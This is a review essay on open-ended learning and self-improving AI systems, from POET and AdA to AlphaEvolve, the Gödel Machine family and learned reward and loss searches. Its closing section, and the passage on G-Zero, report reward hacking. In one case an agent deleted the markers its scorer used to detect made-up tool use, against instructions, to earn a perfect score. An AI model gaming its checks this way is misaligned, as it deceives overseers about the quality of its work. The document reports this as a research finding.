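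The first two comparisons favour POET because the team tested its rivals on courses chosen from those POET had already solved. The gradual sequence also had a smaller training budget than POET. It got only as many steps as POET had spent on the one line of ancestors leading to the target, while POET could also bring in useful learners from its many other lines. The test without transfer is cleaner and gives good evidence that moving learners between tasks helps.

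*Enhanced POET* (2020) followed. Uber, the team's employer, said it had more diverse environments, an improved algorithm and a new measure of progress. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for simple video games, which had also produced levels that direct training could not solve. Neither version removes the limit that Clune pointed out in the original, which is that changing the numbers that describe an obstacle course will never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. Hughes and colleagues add that POET must level off once its robots can cross every terrain those numbers can describe.

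### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind responded by building a much larger space of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a task combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, added rules about how objects react. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent, AdA, has to discover them by experimenting. In training, AdA gets one to six attempts at each task and can use its memory of earlier attempts to improve.

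The new version of XLand allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The team combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion. At any given moment, most of these are too hard or too easy to teach AdA much. The team therefore selected tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible score and AdA's score. Regret is zero on a task AdA has mastered, and also on an impossible one, where perfect play earns nothing. Nobody knows the best possible score on billions of tasks, so the team estimated regret from errors in AdA's predictions.

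The system keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. AdA trains on archived tasks part of the time. The rest of the time, the system draws a new task at random and swaps it for the archive's lowest-ranked task if the new task's estimated regret is higher. As AdA improved, the archive filled with more complex tasks, although complexity was not a selection criterion.

AdA trained this way did much better on new tasks than an agent that practised on tasks picked at random, even when the team counted the extra computation needed to select tasks. The team also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more attempts, at about the same rate, though the human players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a task that required using one object to push another, which people could do. Such pushing almost never comes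 up in XLand, even though its pool contains 25 billion tasks.

Training on 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million, particularly for larger networks. But AdA's novelty levels off after one month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. They think AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times the computation. A 2026 survey by Hoppmann and Scholz still ends its history of landmark meta-learning systems with AdA. The most active recent work on generated tasks uses language models, which start with information about things such as doors and chess.

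### Language models that write their own problems

In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one model both writes and solves small programming puzzles. It might write a function that reverses a list and drops the first item, choose the input [1, 2, 3], and then have to predict the output as solver. Running the code gives [2, 1], so nobody has to supply the correct answer. Other puzzles hide the input or the function instead. According to *SPADE* (2026), the process starts from a single function that returns its input unchanged, and the reward for writing a puzzle is one minus the solver's success rate, or 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed.

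Other systems keep the division between a proposer and a solver but change what the proposer aims for.

| System | What decides which problems the model trains on | Did improvement continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The proposer earns more for puzzles that the solver often fails | *CoSPlay* (2026) judges the gains limited for a very high training cost |
| R-Zero | The proposer earns more when the solver's answers to a question disagree | It levelled off after a few rounds, as *SPADE* reports |
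| G-Zero | The proposer earns more when its hint changes how likely the model is to give a certain answer | *G-Zero* (2026) reports two rounds, after which a third collapsed |
| The Frontier Must Grow | Nobody trains the proposer, and an interpreter (a program that runs code) labels everything it writes | *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled as the stock of verified problems grew |

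*CoSPlay* proposes a rival method that needs no training, so its negative assessment of Absolute Zero is not independent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, is more positive and finds that self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers. Its examples include map-processing programs, hard mathematics problems and formal theorem proving. In theorem proving, one model proposes statements, another tries to prove them, and a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. The survey also cites a systematic study that found collapse is the normal result when either of two safeguards fails. One safeguard controls what enters the training data, and the other ties the reward to something outside the model.

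In *G-Zero*, training on open-ended writing, which no program can mark right or wrong, collapsed in the third round. A quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs of answers because the model's answers had become too short. *G-Zero* attributes this partly to reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend. The proposer had found odd hints that changed the model's behaviour a lot without telling it anything useful. This was one exploratory run with one small model, and a better filter or a different reward might have prevented the collapse.

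Even an interpreter can't catch every error. If a model takes "sort the names" to mean sorting them by length, the interpreter will correctly report what the wrong program does, and nothing will contradict the misreading. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) plants such misreadings in a model and tests whether self-play removes them. External feedback corrected only the errors it could contradict, and the range of problems the model wrote narrowed over the rounds. Letting the model write its own tests may not help much. The same preprint cites evidence that tests written after the code catch 14% of its faults, while independently written tests catch 25%.

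*The Frontier Must Grow* provides the best evidence here of continued gains. A model proposes programs, an interpreter supplies the correct outputs, and the stock of training problems keeps growing. But the model has only 4 billion weights, and a small model can still learn a lot from easy programs. The experiment would be more relevant to frontier laboratories if it started with a model that could already solve most of the problems it wrote.

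How the model trains on its own problems matters too. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can store new knowledge, such as unfamiliar software documentation, in its weights. Absolute Zero scored 0.0%. When the model instead imitated solutions to problems it had written from the documentation, it scored 22.5%. *SE-Bench* concludes that the self-made problems were good enough and that reinforcement learning was the obstacle. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model already sometimes gives, so it is a poor way to teach facts that the model doesn't know.

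For open-ended meta-learning, the difference between hard problems and useful ones matters most. Absolute Zero would give its proposer a good reward for a tedious puzzle with 300 steps of arithmetic that the solver usually fails and learns little from. An outer loop would have to check whether practising on the puzzle improved the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) comes closer to this by rewarding the proposer for where it moves the solver. Such rewards can still go wrong, as in G-Zero, whose proposer was also rewarded for its effect on the model and ended up producing large but worthless effects.

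### Generated reward functions

Generating a task includes deciding what counts as success. On long tasks, a reward given only for success often comes too rarely to learn from, and agents tend to exploit rewards that people add for intermediate steps. Eureka evolves reward code for simulated robots using a language model that isn't trained on the results. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model that suggests the rewards.

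Their system, DERL, is an outer loop in the full sense. A small language model writes several reward formulas, and each formula trains a separate agent. The system then tests the agents on tasks held back for the purpose, and uses their success rates to train the formula-writer with GRPO. People supply the ingredients. For text-based household tasks, $g_1$ records whether the agent succeeded, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ give the average quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

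$$R = g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

An agent that succeeds, with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three thirds, earns $1 + 0.25 - 0 = 1.25$.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by agents with 1.5 billion weights, averaged over four runs. New kinds are types of task that did not appear in training.

| Reward used in training | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, new kinds | Science tasks, familiar | Science tasks, new kinds |
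|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Best hand-designed reward (RLVMR) | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The gain on new kinds of household task is large. On science tasks, changing the formula during training doubled the score on familiar tasks but hardly helped on new kinds, so the agents may have learned those tasks better without improving at science tasks in general. In mathematics, where a correct answer is already a good signal, DERL raised the score on a standard set from 59.1% to 60.9%.

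The final agent trains for no longer than its rivals, but the search takes additional computation. It needs either a shortened training run for every formula in every round or, in the version that changes formulas, as many full runs as there are formulas per round. Cheng and colleagues report that their trained proposer also beat an untrained language model and random search given the same computation, a comparison that many architecture searches lacked. The searches lasted between 3 and 16 rounds, too few to tell whether the gains would have continued.

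### Simulators learned from video

XLand's designers had to program its physics. A world model instead learns to predict what happens next, often from video, and can then serve as a simulator. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues cited DeepMind's Genie and OpenAI's video generator Sora as signs that this could work. They argued that such simulators, combined with a model that judges success, could supply an open-ended series of tasks far more varied and realistic than XLand's. At sufficient scale, training on these tasks might produce agents that adapt to unfamiliar tasks better than people do.

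This was a proposal, and the paper reports no agent that became generally capable by training in a generated world. An agent trained with reinforcement learning could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes about physics as readily as G-Zero's proposer exploited its reward. The simulator also needs a source of tasks, since simulating a realistic kitchen doesn't determine what the agent should do in it. If world models do work as training grounds, their main contribution would be to lift the limit that POET and AdA reached, because nobody would have to list in advance what a world can contain.

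### Who makes the environments for frontier models

Laboratories need more environments for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than they can easily make themselves. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. They found that making tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck, because without good ones laboratories may waste much of the computation they spend on reinforcement learning. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and those for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, are growing quickly. The interviewees worried most about models exploiting flaws in the grading to score well without doing the tasks properly.

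People still seem to do much of the work. Engineers copy existing websites to train models to use computers, and SemiAnalysis describes this copying as rote work that laboratories have largely outsourced. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data company Mercor describes a shift from low-skilled crowd work to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Invisible Technologies, another supplier, says an environment needs expert input at every stage. Suppliers of experts have an interest in saying so, but Wing VC, an investment firm, also notes that people still define or grade some tasks by hand, and that many environments break when the software they imitate changes.

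The best public evidence of models making tasks is DeepSeek's account of training a model to write them while other agents build, test and repair them. None of these sources gives the percentage of tasks made by experts or by models, and the market operates largely in private, so the split at the frontier is unknown. It probably varies by subject, because a model can turn a public software project into thousands of coding tasks, whereas a realistic insurance claim requires someone who knows how insurers work.

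Neither the suppliers nor DeepSeek describes choosing tasks by the learner's progress. Invisible Technologies wants a model to solve a task in at least 2–3% of its attempts, since a model that never succeeds gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward. DeepSeek rewards its task-writer for difficulty. Both companies measure how hard a task is for a model, but neither reports measuring how much the model improved from practising on it. On this evidence, frontier laboratories have automated part of task-making without building an outer loop. AdA's regret came closer to measuring progress, because it estimated how much the agent still had to gain, and DERL measured the improvement directly, but with agents hundreds of times smaller than frontier models.

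Better environments may also matter less than the market assumes. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that rapidly improving them is unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend. DeepSeek attributes nearly all of its post-training gains to better data and environments. Both claims can be true if laboratories have been improving their environments all along, since the trend would then already include the effect.

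### Whether a task generator is as hard to build as general AI

One objection to Clune's third pillar, the automatic generation of learning environments, is that building the generator is as hard as building general AI. To always invent the right next challenge, the generator would need to know what the learner can do, what it could learn soon and what would be worth learning, much as a very good teacher would.

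POET is a partial answer, because it chose tasks without judgement. It changed numbers at random and discarded courses that were too hard or too easy, and this was enough to teach robots things that direct training couldn't. Evolution had no teacher either. But POET's space of courses was so small that almost any solvable one was worth learning. *OMNI* (2023) points out that in a larger space, a system that selects tasks only by how fast the learner improves can be distracted by endless variations of dull tasks. An agent that has learned to collect five pieces of wood could go on to six, then seven, improving a little each time and never learning to build anything.

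*OMNI* therefore uses a pretrained model to judge which tasks are interesting. In the survival game Crafter, the researchers told GPT-3 which tasks the agent already did well and asked which others a person would find interesting to learn next. The system then multiplied the chance of choosing a boring task by 0.001. If collecting six pieces of wood was judged boring and building a table interesting, and the two had started out equally likely, the agent would now practise building the table a thousand times as often. GPT-3 could not play the game well enough to replace the agent, but recognising a worthwhile task is easier than mastering it. Its judgments of what is worthwhile came from the human writing it was trained on.

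This answers the objection reasonably well for a laboratory that already has a strong language model. It gives less support to the strong claim that search will replace pretrained models, since the search now depends on one. Human taste is also a limited guide to stepping stones. A judge like GPT-3 might well have rejected radar research as a way to heat food, even though that research led to the microwave oven.

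## Experiments in which language models rewrite programs and agents

Pretrained models can judge tasks, as in OMNI, and can also propose the next candidate in a search, which older searches did by random mutation. Random edits break most programs, which is one reason the search that found the optimiser Lion had to evaluate 30,000 candidates. Language models have trained on a huge amount of working code, so many more of their edits run and do something sensible. A search that uses them may need only a few hundred candidates.

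Nearly all such searches repeat the same steps:

1. Pick an earlier program from the archive.
2. Show it to a language model, often with its score or a record of its failures, and ask for a change.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Add it to the archive if it meets some condition, and begin again.

The language model's weights stay the same throughout. Only the archive grows, so the model's suggestions can improve only because it sees better programs.

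### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and has used on its own software and chips. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve builds each prompt from several earlier programs and their scores. A fast Gemini model makes many suggestions, and a slower, stronger one makes fewer but better ones. Each suggestion specifies a passage in the program and its replacement. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, and only those that pass go on to tests that need more computation. The archive keeps strong programs of different kinds in separate populations, because the current best program may not lead to further improvements.

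AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The method that students learn takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with $7 \times 7 = 49$. The team gave AlphaEvolve a program that looks for such methods by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that program's starting values, loss function and optimiser. This counts as a narrow example of meta-learning because an outer loop changed how an inner loop learned, but only for a single family of problems.

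The team also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. To check whether evolution helped, the researchers removed the archive and had the models try to improve the same starting program each time. This did worse on both problems used for the check. A computer can score answers to all of these problems exactly. That is rarely possible in a search over learners, because training the same learner twice can give different scores.

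### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs but not its own code, while the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about changes to a coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

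The search starts with one simple agent, which has Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt, a tool for running commands, and a file editor that can only overwrite whole files. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents. OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing a child. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and joins the archive only if it can still edit code. Children that pass attempt 50 more tasks, and on the main benchmark the strongest then attempt another 140.

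The formula for picking parents balances success against neglect. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability $p_i$ of picking agent $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor climbs towards 1 as an agent's score rises past 50%, and the second shrinks with every working child. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 40% and has none. Then

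$$w_A = 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.10, \qquad w_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \times 1 \approx 0.27$$

The search picks A with probability $0.10/0.37$, or 27%, and B with probability 73%. If neither had any children, it would pick A with probability 65%. The search can pick any agent without a perfect score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, agents using OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had gained an editor that could show part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded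 them.

Zhang and colleagues then disabled parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved on the benchmark subsets used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive, so each agent changes the latest one | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
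| Archive, but the highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the search made almost no progress, because one bad change spoils everything after it. This is the clearest support so far for the idea of stepping stones in a search led by a language model. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. When the clumsy original agent made every change, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so at most 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain depended on agents getting better at changing themselves. With about 200 tasks per agent, luck alone could easily produce a gap of 5 points. On Polyglot, the researchers ran the full system three times and it averaged 40.7% with little variation, so the gap there is unlikely to come from one lucky run of the full system.

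The budgets in this comparison were also unequal. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each of the first two cut-down versions cost about $10,000. About half of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with a third for those two versions, and only children that can edit code go on to the longer tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth paying more for than one that stalls. That argument is fair for the version without an archive, which barely improved. It is less clear for the version with a fixed editor, which might have closed some of the gap with another $12,000.

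The search procedure stayed fixed, including the formula above and the rule for admitting agents to the archive. Zhang and colleagues say that letting agents change it could have taken exponentially more computation. They also considered letting agents rewrite the underlying model's training script, but left that for later because it too would have required too much computation. So the Darwin Gödel Machine searches over scaffolds, and the experiment does not show that it can improve a model.

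### The same gain from a better model

Much of the 30-point gain reflects how badly the starting agent used its model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0%, no better than before, while the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The starting agent was evidently limited by its crude scaffold. In October 2024, months before the experiment, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the full benchmark with a simple scaffold built around a command line and an editor that replaces passages of text. The tasks were not exactly the same, but two weeks of search seem to have produced roughly what a few engineers had already built.

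Newer models then far surpassed it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 32 points above the 49% of 13 months earlier, and most of the gain came from a better model. Zhang and colleagues accept that, with stronger models, simple scaffolds are enough for current coding benchmarks, but they expect tools, memory and parallel attempts to remain useful on harder work.

Neither gain is as solid as it looks, because SWE-bench has serious flaws. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had filtered so that every task would be solvable. Epoch AI now rates this benchmark as flawed and describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had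 tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might score well below 100%. The tasks are also narrow, as the first 60 in the search came from only two Python projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, double the starting agent's score, although it had not evolved on that benchmark. But when the Polyglot agent ran on two Claude models instead of o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by just over one percentage point, or about three exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the improvements generalise. The small gain fits better with the view that the search had mainly compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

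### Choosing parents and reading failures

The first successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, picks parents by the success of their descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the rule. An agent and all its descendants form a clade. For each agent, the search draws a random number from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\kappa(1+s), \kappa(1+f))$, where $s$ and $f$ are the total numbers of tasks that members of its clade have solved and failed, and $\kappa$ controls how variable the draws are. The search then branches from the agent with the highest draw.

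Suppose agent X solved 30 of its 60 tasks, but its two children solved only 12 of 60 each. X's clade has 54 successes in 180 attempts, so its draws will cluster around 0.30. Agent Y solved 24 of 60, and its only child solved 36 of 60. Y's clade has 60 successes in 120 attempts, so its draws will cluster around 0.50. The search will nearly always branch from Y, although X solved more tasks itself. An agent that solves many tasks may be hard to improve, perhaps because its code is tangled, and its children's results show this.

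The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps that rule but changes what an agent looks at before it edits itself. In the two earlier systems, each change responds to a single failure, which may have had an unusual cause. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks to find a weakness common to both, or it can compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task and borrow whatever worked.

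They support the idea with a simple model. An agent has $L$ components, of which $d$ are faulty, and each task requires $k$ randomly chosen components to work. The chance of solving a task is then

$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^{k}$$

With 20 components, 5 of them faulty, and tasks that need 3, the chance that all three work is $0.75^3$, or 42%. If the agent fails a task that needs its file search, editor and test runner, any of the three could be faulty. If it also fails a task that needs the editor, planner and memory, and one fault caused both failures, the fault must be in the editor.

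The mathematics is sound, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are too. Two failures can have different causes, in which case the comparison points to the wrong component. The computer simulation sets in advance how much comparisons help, so it shows how much faster the search would be if they do help. Finding out whether they do requires tests with real agents.

In the experiments with real agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. This is higher than the public leaderboard score of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has perhaps 117 times as many parameters. But the search had adapted Qwen's scaffold to this benchmark, while GPT-5 used a general-purpose one. More interestingly, the scaffold also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. That is much better evidence of generality than the Darwin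 Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot, and it suggests that scaffold search can still improve the performance of 2026 models, at least small ones. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so Polyglot can't show whether the gains would continue.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

People designed the selection rules of all three Gödel machines, and the machines cannot change them. Hopes for accelerating self-improvement depend on removing that limit. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO already stored its own problem-solving rules in a form that it could rewrite. But Ren and colleagues point out that it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

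*Hyperagents* (2026), on which Jenny Zhang and Clune also worked, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine in this direction. Each agent contains both the code that does a task and the code that proposes changes, and the search may edit either. This matters outside programming. A coding agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at rewriting itself, but there is no reason to expect the same of an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers. The researchers report that their agents added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance to their own improvement procedure, and that these additions also helped in new fields. If other groups confirm this, it will be the closest result yet to learning how to improve, although the underlying model's weights did not change.

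Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, propose a stricter separation between two loops. An inner loop adapts the scaffold to one task, and an outer loop changes the inner loop's prompts, scoring and settings according to how well it did across many tasks. This closely matches the two-loop formula for meta-learning, with the scaffold in place of the weights. They work for Sylph.AI, which plans to sell a product based on the idea, and they present a design without results. The search would need considerable compute. If the inner loop takes 20 attempts per task, and the outer loop compares 50 versions of the procedure on 10 tasks, the search must run the agent $20 \times 10 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ times. Their design also always continues from the best version so far, a strategy that did markedly worse than keeping a full archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine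 experiments.

### Searches for better learning rules

Scaffolds do not learn, so these results bear only indirectly on open-ended meta-learning. Some researchers have applied the same kind of search to training itself. DiscoPOP is a 2024 project from the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that also took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It used a language model to write loss functions for preference optimisation, a stage of training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to shift a model towards the better ones. The researchers trained a model with each proposed loss and fed the score back to the language model. The winning loss blends two simpler ones, and changes the mixture according to how strongly the model already favours the better answer. Sakana AI calls it a state-of-the-art algorithm.

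A later Sakana AI system, ShinkaEvolve, found a loss function for training models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, as DeepSeek's do. Without such a loss, training tends to overuse some sub-networks and neglect others. The company reports that the new loss improves these models, and that ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 samples on the optimisation problems it tackled. If searches can be this short, the compute each inner loop uses matters much less.

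The most ambitious attempt uses language models to write entire reinforcement-learning algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules. To encourage new ideas, they forbade standard ingredients such as estimating future rewards from the agent's own predictions, which both DQN and PPO do in some form. They scored each rule by training agents from scratch five times on each of five simple control tasks, for a total of 25 training runs. Each search ran for ten generations, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. GPT-5.2 did much better than Claude, whose rules the researchers dropped.

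The table compares the better of the two best evolved rules with the best of four hand-designed ones. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative. Two further tasks ended in ties.

| Task | Best hand-designed rule | Better evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 (DQN) | 260.6 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 (DQN) | −78.7 |
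| Reacher | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 |
| Pusher | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,988 (SAC) | 2,408 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 |

The evolved rules won three tasks and lost five. Their win on Swimmer was striking, and the search had not used that task for scoring. But SAC (soft actor-critic), a hand-designed rule for continuous movements, scored two to three times as high on the two hardest walking and running tasks. The scores overstate how well all the methods did, because each one records the best moment of a training run, and the evolved rules often got worse afterwards. The evolved rules also went through an extra stage that tuned their settings.

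Sygkounas and colleagues say that their rules recombine known mechanisms in new ways, and that they found no fundamentally new form of update. One of the two rules learns to predict the environment, plans a few steps ahead, and trains the agent to imitate the plans. The idea is sensible, but researchers had tried its parts before. The same was true of DiscoPOP's blended loss and of the file editor that the Darwin Gödel Machine arrived at. One would expect this from a language model trained on published code. DiscoRL used no language model, so it had no such store of familiar methods to copy. Recombination may be enough for the modest claim about search, since many useful improvements to transformers combine known parts, but the strong claim needs something more original.

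One of their side experiments supports keeping a varied set of candidates. The search reached a best fitness of about 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it chose which rules to combine by their scores alone, and between 0.65 and 0.69 when it chose partly by how much the rules differed.

### Practice problems for algorithm designers

An outer loop needs many practice problems if its discoveries are to work on new ones. Existing collections contain between 7 and 75 research tasks, few enough that an agent can easily overfit to them. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that generates more. It picks a field, such as image classification, and the parts of the learning algorithm the agent must write, such as the loss or the optimiser. It also chooses which datasets the agent may practise on and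 which are kept hidden for the final test.

The number of tasks grows very quickly. With $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code, the total is

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^{m}-1)\cdot(3^{d}-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The 2 counts the possible starting points, empty files or a standard algorithm, and the 3 counts the possible aims, which are performance, speed and low energy use. The next bracket counts the ways of choosing at least one part to replace. The last bracket counts the ways of assigning each dataset to practice, testing or neither, which is $3^d$ minus the combinations that leave no practice data or no test data. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions of the code, which gives $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 7 \cdot 50 = 4{,}200$ tasks.

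The full count is about 99 billion tasks, but 98% belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. Most are small variations on one another, like POET's obstacle courses and XLand's games. The generator is also limited to 14 fields that people set up, so its task space is large but not open-ended.

Test results so far are discouraging. Goldie and colleagues gave three open language models a fixed selection of tasks and compared their algorithms with the standard ones. The models produced a working algorithm in only 52% to 66% of attempts, and in 18% to 41% when they had to write every part at once. Many failures came from syntax errors, or from code that worked only on data with the same shape as the practice data. Even the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was rated 146 Elo points below the standard algorithms on the hidden datasets, which means the standard algorithms would win about 70%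 of head-to-head comparisons.

On the practice datasets the gap was only 98 points, so some of the models' apparent skill came from fitting the data they had seen. Older benchmarks would not have shown this, because they score an algorithm on the problems it was developed for. The models tested were not the strongest of 2026, and each agent worked alone with a limited number of actions and no archive. A search could succeed despite many failures, as long as the score identified the occasional success. But if that success depends on the practice data, a longer search may only find algorithms that fit the data more closely.

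More varied practice did help in another experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions of the agent that designs algorithms, in effect adding a third loop. Each run made 30 revisions. On hidden datasets in familiar fields, the resulting agent was rated 965 when all 30 revisions used the same task and 1,067 when each used a different task. In fields not used in the revisions, the gain was smaller, from 983 to 1,024, and the margins of error overlap. The effect is small but consistent with the DiscoRL team's finding that richer training environments produced better rules.

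### Editing weights without training

The systems described so far all change code and leave a model's weights alone. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues at six American universities published a preprint in November 2026 on a model that edited its own weights. According to the Rio Times, the model received its own 27 billion weights, some graded answers and a workspace for writing code in each session. It could test itself up to 20 times before it submitted an edit or withdrew it. It withdrew in five of the eight reported sessions in the main protocol. Besides its best edit, it submitted two others, which gained 4.0 points and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

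In a second test, the researchers filled part of one of the model's 64 layers with random noise, and the damaged copy could solve almost nothing. The model found the faulty block and wrote new values for it without looking at the originals. It used only text problems to make the repair, but the repair also restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. This is more impressive than the small gains in mathematics because the model had to locate a fault among billions of numbers.

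Smaller versions of the model failed, either making no edit or breaking themselves with random changes. Two weeks earlier, a group at MIT had described a similar experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit apparently worked by stopping the small model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra couldn't improve another small model that seldom had this problem.

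Both results look like repairs to specific defects. They are still interesting for search because an edit takes a few hours on one graphics processor, while retraining takes far more computation. An outer loop could try thousands of edits and keep the good ones in an archive. But The Rio Times, whose account comes from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication.

### Gamed scores and simple baselines

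Every system here relies on its score, and agents that can edit code have unusual opportunities to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a different goal, to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it used a tool, and the scoring program treated a marker in the model's own text as a sign that the model had made up the tool use. One agent earned a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers, despite instructions not to. Another scored 1.67 out of 2 without exploiting the scoring program. A search guided only by the score would have favoured the first agent. Such behaviour was more common when agents could see the code that checked them.

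Sakana AI writes that, in its two years of building these systems, some self-modifications also passed benchmarks and then failed in real use. It regards such failures as the central engineering problem for self-improving AI, and it has little reason to exaggerate them because it sells the idea.

Searches can overfit without any cheating. If 40 agents each have a true success rate of 35% and each attempts 50 tasks, the best score will typically be almost 50% by luck. Reporting that score would show a gain of about 15 points, even though no agent is better than the others. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full set. The full-set score still more than doubled, so the gain was real, but it was about a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks.

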